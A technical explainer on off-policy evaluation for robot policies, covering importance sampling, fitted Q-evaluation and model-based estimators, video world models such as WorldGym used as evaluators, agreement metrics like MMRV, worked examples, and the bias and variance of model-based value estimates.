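# Model-based off-policy evaluation and what it teaches about video world models as judges of robot policies

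## Estimating a policy's value without running it

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy, or rule for choosing actions, would perform before anyone uses it, based on records produced by other policies. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to collect reward over time. Researchers have studied it in healthcare, education, recommender systems and robotics, where live trials can be slow, expensive or dangerous. One long-standing approach, model-based evaluation, fits a model of the environment to the records and runs the new policy inside that model. Since 2025, several robotics groups have done this with video models, neural networks that generate the camera images a robot would record after each action. Older theory about when an outcome inside a learned model is good evidence about an outcome in the world also applies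 to these evaluators.

Suppose a laboratory has 750 recorded attempts by a robot arm at ten manipulation tasks. For each task, people steered the arm through 50 demonstrations, and partly trained controllers made 25 more attempts. The laboratory has now trained a new controller and wants to know how often it will succeed. *RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used data sets like this, built on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. Because the tasks were simulated, the researchers could check their estimates by running each controller for 200 episodes and counting the successes. On a physical robot, someone has to set up the scene, reset it and stand by during the same check, and repeat this work for every controller under development.

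### Policies, values and horizons

A policy, written π, is a rule that maps what an agent observes to its next action. The new controller is a policy, and so is the habit of a human operator. The state $s_t$ is a description of the world at step $t$ complete enough that the next state depends only on it and on the action $a_t$. For a robot arm, it would include the position and velocity of every object, along with friction and weight. Robots don't have access to the state, only to observations, which are camera images and sometimes joint angles. Two different states can produce the same image, for instance when the gripper blocks the camera's view of whether it is holding anything, so many policies take several recent frames as input.

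The reward $r_t$ is a number that scores step $t$. In robot manipulation it is usually zero until the attempt ends, then 1 for success and 0 for failure. Real robot logs often lack even this final reward, as Deng and colleagues point out, so a person or a program has to label each outcome afterwards. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps over which a policy is evaluated. It ranges from 220 to 520 across the four LIBERO suites.

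The value of a policy is the total reward to expect from it:

$$V^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

The expectation is an average over starting states and any randomness in the policy or environment. The discount factor γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. When the only reward is a 1 for success at the final step and γ equals 1, the sum is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so the value is the success probability. With γ below 1, the value falls below the success probability. On LIBERO's Spatial suite, the policy that Deng and colleagues evaluated succeeded in 84 per cent of episodes, but its value with γ = 0.99 was 0.237. The discount accounts for the whole gap, because a success after about 127 steps counts for only 0.28.

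The policy that collected the data is the behaviour policy, and the policy under evaluation is the target policy. The laboratory's behaviour policy is a mixture of human operators and half-trained networks. The simplest estimate is the fraction of the 750 recorded attempts that succeeded, but this estimates the behaviour policy's value. If all 500 demonstrations and 100 of the other 250 attempts succeeded, the average is 0.80. If the laboratory then records 250 more attempts by the same half-trained networks, with the same rate of success, the average drops to 0.70 without any change to the new controller, because neither figure depends on it.

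An estimator therefore has to infer from the behaviour policy's experience what the target policy's experience would have been. This is difficult because of distribution shift, the difference between the situations in the training data and those the target policy reaches. The shift can build up during an attempt. For example, a controller that grips a mug slightly off-centre soon receives images that no demonstrator produced, and its next action depends on them.

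Coverage is how well the data include the states the target policy visits and the actions it takes. Where coverage is missing, an estimator can only extrapolate by assuming how unseen situations resemble recorded ones. Fifty clean demonstrations of a task cover success well but include few examples of how an attempt goes wrong. The 25 imperfect attempts supply some of these examples.

### Four families of estimators

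Importance sampling reweights logged trajectories by how much likelier the target policy was to produce them. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a trajectory as a product: the chance of the starting state, then, at every step, the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. Dividing the target policy's product by the behaviour policy's cancels everything that belongs to the environment. What remains is a weight made of action probabilities alone:

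$$w=\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy. The estimate is the average, over logged trajectories, of the weight times the total reward. It needs no model of the environment, and it is right on average if the behaviour policy had some chance of taking every action that the target policy takes. But the weight is a product of per-step ratios, so it can become very large or very small. If the target policy was 1.2 times as likely as the behaviour policy to choose each logged action, the weight after 20 steps is 1.2²⁰, or about 38. With a ratio of 0.8 per step, it is about 0.01, roughly 3,300 times smaller. Over the 220 steps of LIBERO's shortest suite, a steady ratio of 1.2 gives a weight above 10¹⁷, and a single trajectory can determine the estimate. One common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights. Another, doubly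 robust estimation, combines the weights with a learned value function. Robot logs also rarely contain the behaviour policy's action probabilities, which are needed to compute the weights, and when a human operated the robot, there are no such probabilities to record.

Stationary density ratios replace the long product with a single ratio for each state-action pair: how often the target policy would visit the pair, divided by how often the pair appears in the data. Multiplying each logged reward by its ratio and averaging gives the target policy's average reward per step, from which its value follows. A longer horizon therefore doesn't mean multiplying more ratios together. But the ratio can't be calculated directly from the logs, because it depends on where a policy that has never run would go. The DICE methods (for "distribution correction estimation") find it by solving a saddle-point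 problem, adjusting one function to minimise an objective and another to maximise it. Deng and colleagues note that nobody has validated this step on high-dimensional camera images.

Fitted Q-evaluation learns the target policy's value function by regression. The function in question, $Q(s,a)$, is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the target policy from then on. It has to be consistent with itself from one step to the next, and the method turns that requirement into a training target for every logged transition from $s$ to $s'$:

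$$y=r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

At the last step of an attempt, the regression target is the success label. At the step before, it is the discounted prediction for the last step, and over many rounds of regression the labels spread backwards to the start. The policy's estimated value is the average of $Q$ over the recorded starting observations, with the target policy choosing the action. The target policy never acts in any environment, real or learned; the method only looks up which action it would choose. Coverage matters here because the policy may choose actions that nobody logged, and the regression has no data on those. When Deng and colleagues tried a random policy that never succeeds, the fitted function gave it a positive value on every task.

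Model-based evaluation fits a dynamics model, a learned predictor of the next state or observation given the current one and an action, together with a model of the reward. It then lets the target policy and the model take turns and averages the rewards of the resulting rollouts:

$$\hat V^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat T}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}\,\hat r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The formula is the definition of value with the learned dynamics $\hat T$ and the learned reward $\hat r$ in place of the real ones. Like fitted Q-evaluation, it does not require the behaviour policy's action probabilities. Its output is easier to inspect than that of fitted Q-evaluation, because each rollout is a complete imaginary attempt that a person can look through to find where it went wrong. However, the model has to predict everything that affects the outcome, including in states that the target policy reaches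 only because of the model's earlier predictions.

### Camera images for states and a judge for rewards

A world-model evaluator is a model-based estimator whose dynamics model generates video. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) define a policy's value as the expected success at the final step for a goal expressed in language. They call estimating this value from previously collected data offline policy evaluation, which is another name for off-policy evaluation. They replace states with sequences of images, so the dynamics model takes past frames and coming actions and produces the next frames. They also replace the reward function with a vision-language model, a network that accepts images and text together. It receives frames from the finished video with the task description, and outputs whether the robot completed the task. A person can also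 judge success from the generated video. The published version of the paper, *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), gave the system the name used in later work.

Quevedo, Liang and Yang also explain why anyone would choose model-based evaluation over other methods. They concede that, for a single task, the dynamics may be harder to learn than the value function, and that a rollout compounds the model's errors. But they argue that many tasks and policies share the same physical world. A $Q$ function belongs to one target policy, so a laboratory has to fit another for each new policy. A dynamics model can in principle serve any policy, and recordings from other tasks and other robots can help train it. This argument leaves open whether such a model is accurate enough in the states a particular policy visits.

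Replacing states with images also narrows the range of policies that can be evaluated. Some policies need joint angles as well as images at every step, and Deng and colleagues observe that a model that generates only images cannot supply the angles.

### Measures of agreement

Researchers test an estimator by comparing its estimates with the known values of policies they have run. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between two uses, evaluation and selection. Evaluation requires an estimate close to the true value, while for selection the estimate only has to help pick a good policy from a pool of candidates.

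Absolute error, $|V^\pi-\hat V^\pi|$, is a metric for the first use. Fu and colleagues prefer it to squared error because it is less sensitive to outliers. Some authors divide it by the true value and report the result as a percentage.

The Pearson correlation $r$ measures how closely the pairs of true and estimated values fit a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, whatever its slope or intercept. Rank correlation compares only how the true and estimated values order the policies. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the usual version, Spearman's, as the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks.

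Regret at $k$ is the true value of the best policy in the pool minus the true value of the best among the $k$ policies with the highest estimates. At $k=1$, it is the value a laboratory loses by choosing the policy with the highest estimate instead of the best one.

The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) comes from Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, who built simulated scenes for testing policies trained on real robot data. They had two complaints about the Pearson correlation. It penalises a simulator that orders the policies correctly but along a curve, and it swings widely when the policies perform about equally well, so that noise in the real trials can decide it. Spearman's version cures only the first complaint, because it counts a swap of two nearly equal policies the same as a swap of a good one and a bad one. MMRV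 weighs each mistake by its real size. For each policy, it takes the largest real performance gap to any policy it was misranked against, then averages over the $N$ policies:

$$\mathrm{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|V_i-V_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[\hat V_i,\hat V_j\text{ in the wrong order}\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise, so lower is better and 0 means a perfect ranking.

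An invented example with three policies shows how far the measures can disagree. In the middle column of the table, every estimate is too high by the same amount. In each of the other two columns of estimates, two policies' values are swapped and the third is correct.

| | Real success rate | All estimates 0.40 too high | B and C swapped | A and B swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
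| Policy B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Policy C | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Pearson correlation | | 1.00 | 0.93 | −0.14 |
| Spearman correlation | | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Regret at 1 | | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The estimates that are 0.40 too high score perfectly on every measure except absolute error. A laboratory that requires a success rate of 0.60 before deployment would approve all three policies based on these estimates, although none has a true success rate that high. Zero absolute error would guarantee a perfect ranking, but inaccurate estimates can also rank the policies perfectly.

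Swapping B and C gives the same Spearman correlation as swapping A and B, 0.50, but the first swap matters little, while the second makes the laboratory pick the wrong policy. The estimator may even have B and C in the right order, because with 100 real trials for each policy, the difference between two success rates near 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.06, which is more than the measured gap between B and C.

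Li and colleagues say they want to measure relative performance, to help researchers decide which design to keep. Ranking measures are right for that purpose. Deng and colleagues have deployment in mind, where a policy must clear a minimum, so they report error in the value alongside the rankings. Work on robot evaluators leans towards ranking measures. For example, *SimFoundry* (2026) reports Pearson correlation and MMRV, and *H2RBench* (2026) reports those two and Spearman correlation.

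The meaning of a correlation also depends on what its points are. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), which runs three robot policies on WorldGym's 17 tasks inside several video models, computes correlations over the 17 tasks for each policy and over all 51 policy-task pairs. *H2RBench* correlates over 16 method-task pairs. Some tasks are easy for every policy, so a video model that reproduces only the differences in task difficulty can have a high correlation over all pairs and still be little help in deciding which policy is better. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) also warns that a simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints, the saved stages of a training run, may misrank a controller that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model. A correlation of 0.9 across five checkpoints of one training run may therefore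 not hold for policies unlike those five.

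## How a learned model turns logged data into a value estimate

A laboratory that uses model-based evaluation fits its dynamics model, also called a transition model, and its reward model to logged transitions. Each transition consists of a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. Zhang, Paine and colleagues (2021), in *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, describe a procedure for $n$ rollouts of horizon $H$, which amounts to the following:

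1. Draw a start state $s_0$ from the recorded start states and set the rollout's total $R_i$ to zero.
2. Sample an action from the target policy, $a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)$.
3. Sample the next state $s_{t+1}$ and the reward $\hat r_t$ from the model, given $s_t$ and $a_t$.
4. Add $\gamma^t\hat r_t$ to $R_i$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the rollout has $H$ steps.
6. Go back to step 1 until there are $n$ rollouts, then average their totals.

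The result is the value estimate, and the spread of the totals gives its standard error:

$$\hat V^\pi=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_i,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{\hat\sigma_R}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $\hat\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ totals.

### A worked example with twelve transitions

Imagine a robot arm that packs parts from a conveyor belt. The belt is either clear or jammed, and at every step the arm works either fast or slowly. When the belt is clear, the arm packs two parts if it works fast and one if it works slowly. When the belt is jammed, it packs none. The reward is the number of parts packed, and the log holds twelve transitions:

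| State | Action | Times logged | Next state clear | Next state jammed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Fast | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Clear | Slow | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Jammed | Fast | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Jammed | Slow | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With so few states, fitting the transition model means dividing one count by another:

$$\hat T(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}$$

$N(s,a)$ is the number of times the log contains action $a$ in state $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ is how many of those steps led to $s'$. The estimated probability is therefore 1/4 that fast work on a clear belt causes a jam and 1/2 that slow work clears a jam. The reward model is the last column of the table.

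The target policy works fast when the belt is clear and slowly when it is jammed. Suppose the belt starts clear, the horizon is three steps, and rewards are not discounted. The expected reward at the first step is 2 because the belt is clear. At the second step, the belt is clear with probability 0.75, so the expected reward is 1.5. At the third step, the belt is clear if it never jammed or if it jammed and slow work cleared it. The probability of this is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.6875, so the expected reward is 1.375. The estimated value is 2 + 1.5 + 1.375 = 4.875 parts.

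The average reward in the log is one part per step, or three parts in three steps. The model's estimate for the target policy is higher because it recombines the logged steps in the proportions that this policy would produce. The target policy never works slowly on a clear belt or fast on a jammed one, so the six transitions with those actions, half the log, do not affect the estimate.

The evaluator can compute an exact sum here because only four rollouts can occur, with totals of 6, 4, 4 and 2 parts. In larger problems it has to sample rollouts, which introduces sampling error that shrinks toward zero as the number of rollouts grows. The totals in this example have a standard deviation of about 1.41, so 100 sampled rollouts would give a standard error of about 0.14, and 10,000 would give about 0.014.

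Suppose the real belt jams after 40 per cent of fast steps. The true value of the policy is then 4.32 parts, and the gap of 0.555 between that and the estimate of 4.875 is model error. The log would not look unusual, because a belt with that jam rate produces exactly one jam in four fast steps about 35 per cent of the time. Ten thousand rollouts would average very close to 4.875, with a standard error of 0.014, about a fortieth of the model error. Only better information about the belt, such as more logged fast steps, can close the gap.

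### From counts to neural networks

Counting works only when states recur. A robot arm's joint angles are continuous, so hardly any logged state appears twice, and the model has to generalize from each logged state to nearby ones. Locally linear models do this by fitting a linear function to the logged transitions closest to the current state and action. Zhang and colleagues note that these models and the earlier tables of counts often had a large model bias, meaning systematic prediction error.

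*PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011), a method for learning controllers from little data, addressed this problem by using a Gaussian process as its dynamics model. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over the functions that might have produced the data. For a new state and action, it returns a mean prediction and a variance, which grows with distance from the logged examples. The computation needed to fit one exactly grows with the cube of the number of transitions, so a hundred times more data takes about a million times more computation.

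*Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning Based on the Synthesis of Artificial Trajectories* (Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to estimate a policy's value without fitting a model. The method begins at a start state and looks up the target policy's action there. It then finds the logged transition whose state and action are closest to that pair, collects its reward and moves to its recorded next state. After $H$ such moves, it has an artificial trajectory made of transitions from different attempts. It builds several of these trajectories and averages their total rewards.

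Every step in an artificial trajectory really happened, so the error comes from the joins, where each logged transition begins near the end of the previous one but seldom exactly there. Fonteneau and colleagues assume that the dynamics, the reward and the policy all change smoothly, which lets them bound the bias by a constant times a measure of how thinly the log covers the space. They also use each transition only once, so that a single lucky outcome in the log cannot recur across trajectories. This uses up data quickly. In the packing example, the four fast steps on a clear belt would run out after one or two trajectories. The method also needs a sensible distance between states, which is hard to define for camera images because two frames can be almost identical pixel by pixel even though the gripper holds a mug in one and has just missed it in the other.

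Neural networks do not need to search the log at prediction time, and they cope with large data sets. In the standard design, a network takes the state and action and outputs a mean and a variance for every dimension of the next state. Zhang and colleagues treat the reward as one more dimension:

$$\hat p(s_{t+1},r_t\mid s_t,a_t)=\mathcal N\big(\mu(s_t,a_t),\ \mathrm{diag}\,\sigma^2(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

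Training adjusts the network's weights to make the logged next states and rewards as probable as possible under this distribution. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 48 combinations of network size and training settings on 80 per cent of the transitions, then chose among them by the probability each model gave to the other 20 per cent. The log doesn't contain the target policy's true value, so it can't be used to choose models directly by the accuracy of their value estimates.

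In the formula, "diag" means that the network draws each dimension independently, given the current state and action. This can produce impossible states. Suppose a gripper holds a cube 10 centimetres above the table, the cube slips by a random amount, and half of the time it slips far enough to fall. The best single Gaussian for the cube's height has a mean of 5 centimetres and a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The most likely prediction is then a cube hovering halfway down, and the network draws the cube's height independently of how far it slipped.

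Zhang and colleagues proposed a model that predicts the dimensions one after another, each given the ones before it:

$$\hat p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)=\prod_{j=1}^{d}\hat p\big(s_{t+1}^{(j)}\mid s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}^{(1)},\dots,s_{t+1}^{(j-1)}\big)$$

The superscripts number the $d$ dimensions of the state. Such a model can sample the slip first, then place the cube near the table if the slip is large and near the gripper if it is small. It fitted held-out transitions better than the standard network and gave more accurate value estimates on the tasks that Zhang and colleagues tried. But it is slower, because each dimension needs its own pass through the network. For the largest state in their data, which had 67 dimensions, one rollout step takes 68 passes, including one for the reward.

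### The same steps in WorldGym

A video frame has far more dimensions than any of these states, and its pixels depend on one another much more strongly. WorldGym (Quevedo et al.) therefore uses a video generator as the dynamics model and keeps the rest of the procedure.

An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and restore it, first turns each frame into a smaller array of numbers called a latent. The dynamics model predicts latents instead of pixels, and the autoencoder's second half turns them back into images that the policy and the judge can use. Developers usually train the autoencoder only to restore images well. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, which reuses WorldGym's transformer design in its experiments, shows that also training the autoencoder to make the next latent easy to predict improved the generated video at the same training budget.

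WorldGym's dynamics model is a diffusion model. In training, the network receives latents of recorded frames with noise added and learns to remove the noise. To generate a frame, it starts from pure noise and removes it over several passes, ten in the first version of WorldGym. The starting noise makes rollouts random, as sampling the next state does in the older procedure, so two rollouts with the same first frame and actions can differ. During training, each frame has its own noise level, which lets the network keep past frames clean while it generates new ones. All parts of a frame can influence one another, and each frame depends on earlier frames but not later ones.

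The model receives the action as conditioning, an extra input that steers the generation. In the first version of WorldGym, the action is a list of seven numbers that command the arm and gripper. A linear layer maps these numbers to a vector as wide as the network's internal representation, and the network adds this to a vector that encodes the current noise level. The sum determines how strongly each layer scales and shifts its signals. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead feeds actions to each frame through cross-attention, which lets a network look up relevant parts of a second input. WorldEval encodes the policy's behaviour and uses that code to drive the generator, according to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) compares four action representations and seven video models on eight manipulation tasks,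 and lists action representation among the factors that affect an evaluator's reliability.

WorldGym generates frames in blocks. Many robot policies output a short run of actions at once, and WorldGym can generate all the corresponding frames together. This is meant to reduce the errors that build up when every generated frame is fed back in as input. In tests of the first version, blocks of nine frames reproduced the recorded arm movements better than single frames did, but blocks of 19 did worse than blocks of nine. A block cannot be longer than the run of actions the policy has already committed to. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used WorldGym to train policies with the same loop. Its policy outputs five actions at a time, so a rollout of 40 actions takes eight turns of the loop.

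The generator receives a context window of the most recent frames in place of the state, and the oldest frames drop out as new ones arrive. Jeon and colleagues keep 77 frames, about five seconds of video, in rollouts that last 30 seconds. If a robot puts a spoon in a drawer, closes the drawer and opens it ten seconds later, no frame in the window shows the spoon going in. Some systems therefore add a separate memory of older frames.

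The first version of WorldGym used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge success. GPT-4o's yes or no at the end of each rollout replaces the sum of rewards, and the share of rollouts with a yes is the estimated success probability.

More rollouts reduce sampling error here too, and they cost less than real trials. Jeon and colleagues generated 4,186 rollouts for eight policies and estimated that such an evaluation takes 100 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 processors. The scores from these rollouts agreed better with results from real robots as the number of trials rose. Some of that improvement may have come from the new scenes and tasks that the additional trials included.

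### Why replaying recorded actions tests less

All the rollouts described so far are closed-loop, meaning the policy chooses each action after seeing what the model generated in response to the last one. Developers often test a video model with an easier method called action replay, or open-loop generation. They give it the first frame of a recorded attempt and all its actions, then compare the generated video with the recording. Jeon and colleagues ran both kinds of test. For the replay test, they generated 20 seconds of video for each of 256 recorded attempts that the model had not trained on and measured the similarity to the real footage. For the closed-loop test, they gave the model only the first frame of a real trial and let the policy choose every action.

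A clear advantage of replay is that every generated frame has a recorded frame to compare it with. In a closed loop, the policy responds to the generated video, so once that video departs from what a real camera would have shown, the policy may act differently and there is no matching recording. Two video models can therefore lead the same policy through different actions from the same first frame. The comparison has to use outcomes instead, such as success rates over many trials.

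A model can pass a replay test and still be a poor evaluator, for at least two reasons. First, the model's errors don't affect the actions in a replay, because the actions were recorded in advance. If the generated mug is a centimetre too far to the left, the recorded arm still follows its original path. In a closed loop, the policy would reach for the mug where it appears in the generated image, and the next prediction would start from a situation that is not in the recording and may not be in the training data either.

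Second, recorded actions reveal part of the outcome. When an operator closes the gripper, lifts the arm and moves it to a basket, the later movements imply that the grasp worked. A video model that generates a block of frames together can use later actions in the block to infer whether an earlier grasp succeeded. Even a model that generates one frame at a time will look accurate on recordings of successful attempts if it always shows the object in the gripper after the gripper closes. An evaluator is useful only if it also shows failed grasps when a policy's aim is slightly off.

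Similarity measures are also difficult to use because the pixels that decide success may be a small part of the image. The first version of WorldGym compared block lengths by measuring error on the robot arm. Quevedo and colleagues report that WorldGym reproduces robot motion faithfully but that realistic interaction with objects remains hard, so measuring error only on the arm tests what the model already does well.

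Anyone who evaluates a policy in closed loop assumes that, when the robot takes a given series of actions, the model produces each possible course of events about as often as reality would. *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, targets this assumption, which Reka says is rarely tested directly. One way to test it more directly would be to let the policy act on generated frames while a real or simulated robot carries out the same actions. Both videos would then follow one action sequence, as in replay, but the policy would have chosen those actions in response to the model's images.

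### What the packing example leaves out

In the packing example, the state included everything that mattered. A video evaluator starts from images, and WorldGym needs only one. An image may not show whether a closed milk carton is full or a drawer is locked. To estimate a success probability, the model should generate rollouts with full and empty cartons in the proportions that the robot will meet. It has to learn those proportions from its training videos, in which most cartons may have been empty. The carton's weight must also stay the same throughout a rollout, even after the frames that showed the arm straining to lift it have dropped out of the context window. A transition model fitted to complete states has neither problem, because the weight is one of its inputs.

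All twelve transitions in the packing log described the belt under evaluation, but video world models learn from data collected elsewhere. WorldGym's training data come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings from many kinds of robots and tasks. Jeon and colleagues took Wan2.1, a general model that generates video from text, and trained it further on DROID, a large set of real robot recordings. They then evaluated policies in scenes from RoboArena, a benchmark run on the same type of robot in other places. This training lets a model give an estimate for a kitchen that appears in no log, which a table of counts cannot do. The drawback is that nobody can look up how much evidence supports an estimate. The packing table shows that the log contains two slow steps on a jammed belt, but no similar count exists for a particular camera image and arm movement, even with *GigaWorld-1*'s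 training set of more than 12,000 hours.

Finally, the reward model is no longer fitted to the log. Zhang and colleagues could fit theirs because every logged transition included a reward. The judge in WorldGym is a general-purpose model that has not been fitted to the laboratory's outcomes, and its instructions define success. The first version told the judge to ignore the identity of objects that low resolution made hard to recognise, so a robot that put the wrong object in the basket could be marked successful. Jeon and colleagues have their judge award 0 to 5 points for progress, so that a policy keeps credit for what it achieved before the generated video broke down. The average score estimates expected progress, which can differ between two policies with the same success probability. Real trials can confirm that estimate only if they are scored by the same rule.

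## Bias from limited data, a wrong model class and an imperfect judge of success

In the packing example, the log contained both of the actions that the target policy takes, and the estimate was still about half a part too high. That error could have been due to chance, since another log of twelve transitions might have given an estimate that was too low. Bias is the mean estimate over all the logs the laboratory might have collected, minus the true value. A model-based estimate can be biased even when the target policy stays within the data, because the log is too small, the chosen kind of model cannot match the environment, or the judge marks some outcomes wrongly.

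### How unbiased probabilities give a biased value

Suppose a robot completes a task only if ten steps in a row succeed, each with probability 0.9. The true success probability is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The laboratory has to estimate the 0.9 from a log. Say that half of the logs it might have collected give 0.85 and the other half give 0.95, so the per-step estimate is right on average. The estimated success probability for the whole task is then either 0.85¹⁰, about 0.20, or 0.95¹⁰, about 0.60. These average 0.40, which is higher than the true 0.35.

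The bias appears because the laboratory uses one estimate for all ten steps. A log that makes one step look too easy makes all ten look too easy, and the resulting overestimate of 0.25 is larger than the underestimate of 0.15 from a log that makes them look too hard. If the laboratory estimated each step's probability from separate data, the errors would be independent, and the average of the product would equal the product of the averages, which is 0.35.

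The bias can also be negative. Suppose a robot has ten tries at a grasp, needs only one success, and succeeds with probability 0.1 on each try. Its true probability of succeeding at least once is 0.65. Single-try estimates of 0.05 and 0.15 give 0.40 and 0.80, which average 0.60.

When the errors are small, a second-order approximation gives the size of the bias:

$$\mathbb E[f(\hat p)]\approx f(p)+\tfrac12 f''(p)\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)$$

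In the ten-step task, $f(p)=p^{10}$, and the second derivative $f''$ measures how sharply this function curves. An estimate of $p$ from 36 logged attempts at the step has a standard deviation of 0.05, for which the formula gives a bias of 0.048. Collecting a hundred times more data, or 3,600 attempts, divides the bias by a hundred, to 0.0005, but divides the standard deviation of the value estimate only by ten, from about 0.19 to 0.019.

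The packing estimate has this kind of bias too. With the real jam rate of 40 per cent, the true value is 4.32 parts. The estimate averages 4.44 over all logs with the same number of steps for each state and action. The extra 0.12 comes entirely from estimating the chance that the belt stays clear twice in a row, because that calculation uses the estimated jam rate twice. Single estimates have a standard deviation of 0.89, so the bias would be hard to notice.

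For any environment with a finite number of states, an unlimited horizon and γ below 1, the values of all states follow from one formula:

$$V=(I-\gamma P)^{-1}r=r+\gamma Pr+\gamma^2P^2r+\dots$$

$P$ is the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the target policy, $r$ lists the expected reward in each state, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The bias comes from the later terms of the sum on the right, which multiply the estimated matrix by itself, so an error in one probability is also multiplied by itself. Each term contains the rewards only once, so if the transition probabilities were exact, errors in the average rewards would make the value estimate noisy without biasing it.

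### Evidence from a mail-order catalogue

*Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004) derives formulas for the bias and variance of such estimates. It separates internal variance, which is the randomness of individual rollouts, from parametric variance, which is how much the estimate would change if the laboratory had fitted its model to a different log.

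Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, give a fuller version, with separate counts for each action:

$$\mathbb E[\hat V]\approx V+\gamma^2XQV+\gamma XB,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\hat V)\approx XWX^{\top},\qquad X=(I-\gamma P)^{-1}$$

The entry $X_{ij}$ is the expected number of visits to state $j$ after a start in state $i$, with later visits discounted. The matrix $Q$ combines these visits with the errors in the transition probabilities:

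$$Q_{ij}=\sum_k \mathrm{Cov}(\hat P_{ij},\hat P_{ik})\,X_{ki}$$

Since $X_{ki}$ counts returns to state $i$, $Q$ is zero if the policy can never return to a state it has left. The vector $B$ is the corresponding term for rewards that depend on the next state, and it is zero under the same condition. So, as in the ten-step example, the bias comes from using the same estimated probability more than once.

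The diagonal matrix $W$ contains the noise that each state contributes:

$$W_{ii}=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid i)^2}{N(i,a)}\,\mathrm{Var}\big(r+\gamma V(s')\mid i,a\big)$$

A state matters most when the policy visits it often, its outcomes vary a lot and the log contains few examples of it. The formulas require at least one logged example of every action in every state, and they ignore third-order and higher terms. They also contain the true probabilities, which the user has to replace with estimates. The bias shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ and the standard deviation in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of logged examples of the rarest state-action pair that the policy uses. Mannor and colleagues concluded in 2004 that correcting the bias is not worthwhile, because the standard deviation is usually much larger.

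They tested this on records from a mail-order women's clothing company. On each of 133 mailing dates over six years, the company chose which customers to send a catalogue. The reward was the profit from any purchase minus the mailing cost of about 65 cents. The state combined how recently a customer had bought something, how many items she had bought and their average price. Each of these had four levels, which gave 64 states.

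In the 2007 test, Mannor and colleagues randomly divided 164 million observations of 1.72 million customers into 250 subsamples of about 657,000 observations each. They fitted a separate model to each subsample and used it to estimate the value of the company's own mailing policy, with γ = 0.98 per mailing period. The model fitted to all the data gave $28.54 per customer, averaged equally over the 64 states. The 250 estimates averaged $28.65, which was not a statistically significant difference, but their standard deviation was $0.97, and 95 per cent of them lay between $26.59 and $30.49. A company with only one subsample could easily have been wrong by a dollar.

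The bias was larger when the discount factor γ was closer to 1, which gives the far future more weight. With subsamples of about 1.6 million observations, it rose from 0.42 per cent of the value at γ = 0.98 to 2.38 per cent at γ = 0.996, while the standard deviation rose from 3.33 to 5.26 per cent. The formulas predicted the spread well. At γ = 0.98, 69 per cent of the estimates were within one predicted standard deviation of the full-data value and 96 per cent were within two, close to the 68 and 95 per cent that a normal distribution implies. At γ = 0.996, the shares dropped to 63 and 92 per cent.

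However, the $28.54 benchmark comes from a model with the same 64 states, not from observed profit, so the test measures only the error from limited data. If those states leave out something important about customers, all 251 models have the same error. There is a hint of such an omission in the 2004 experiment, where Mannor and colleagues kept each customer's history whole and the predicted spread fitted less well than it did on artificial data. They thought the fit was worse because real purchase histories do not come from a true Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In 2007 they avoided this problem by sampling single observations instead of whole histories.

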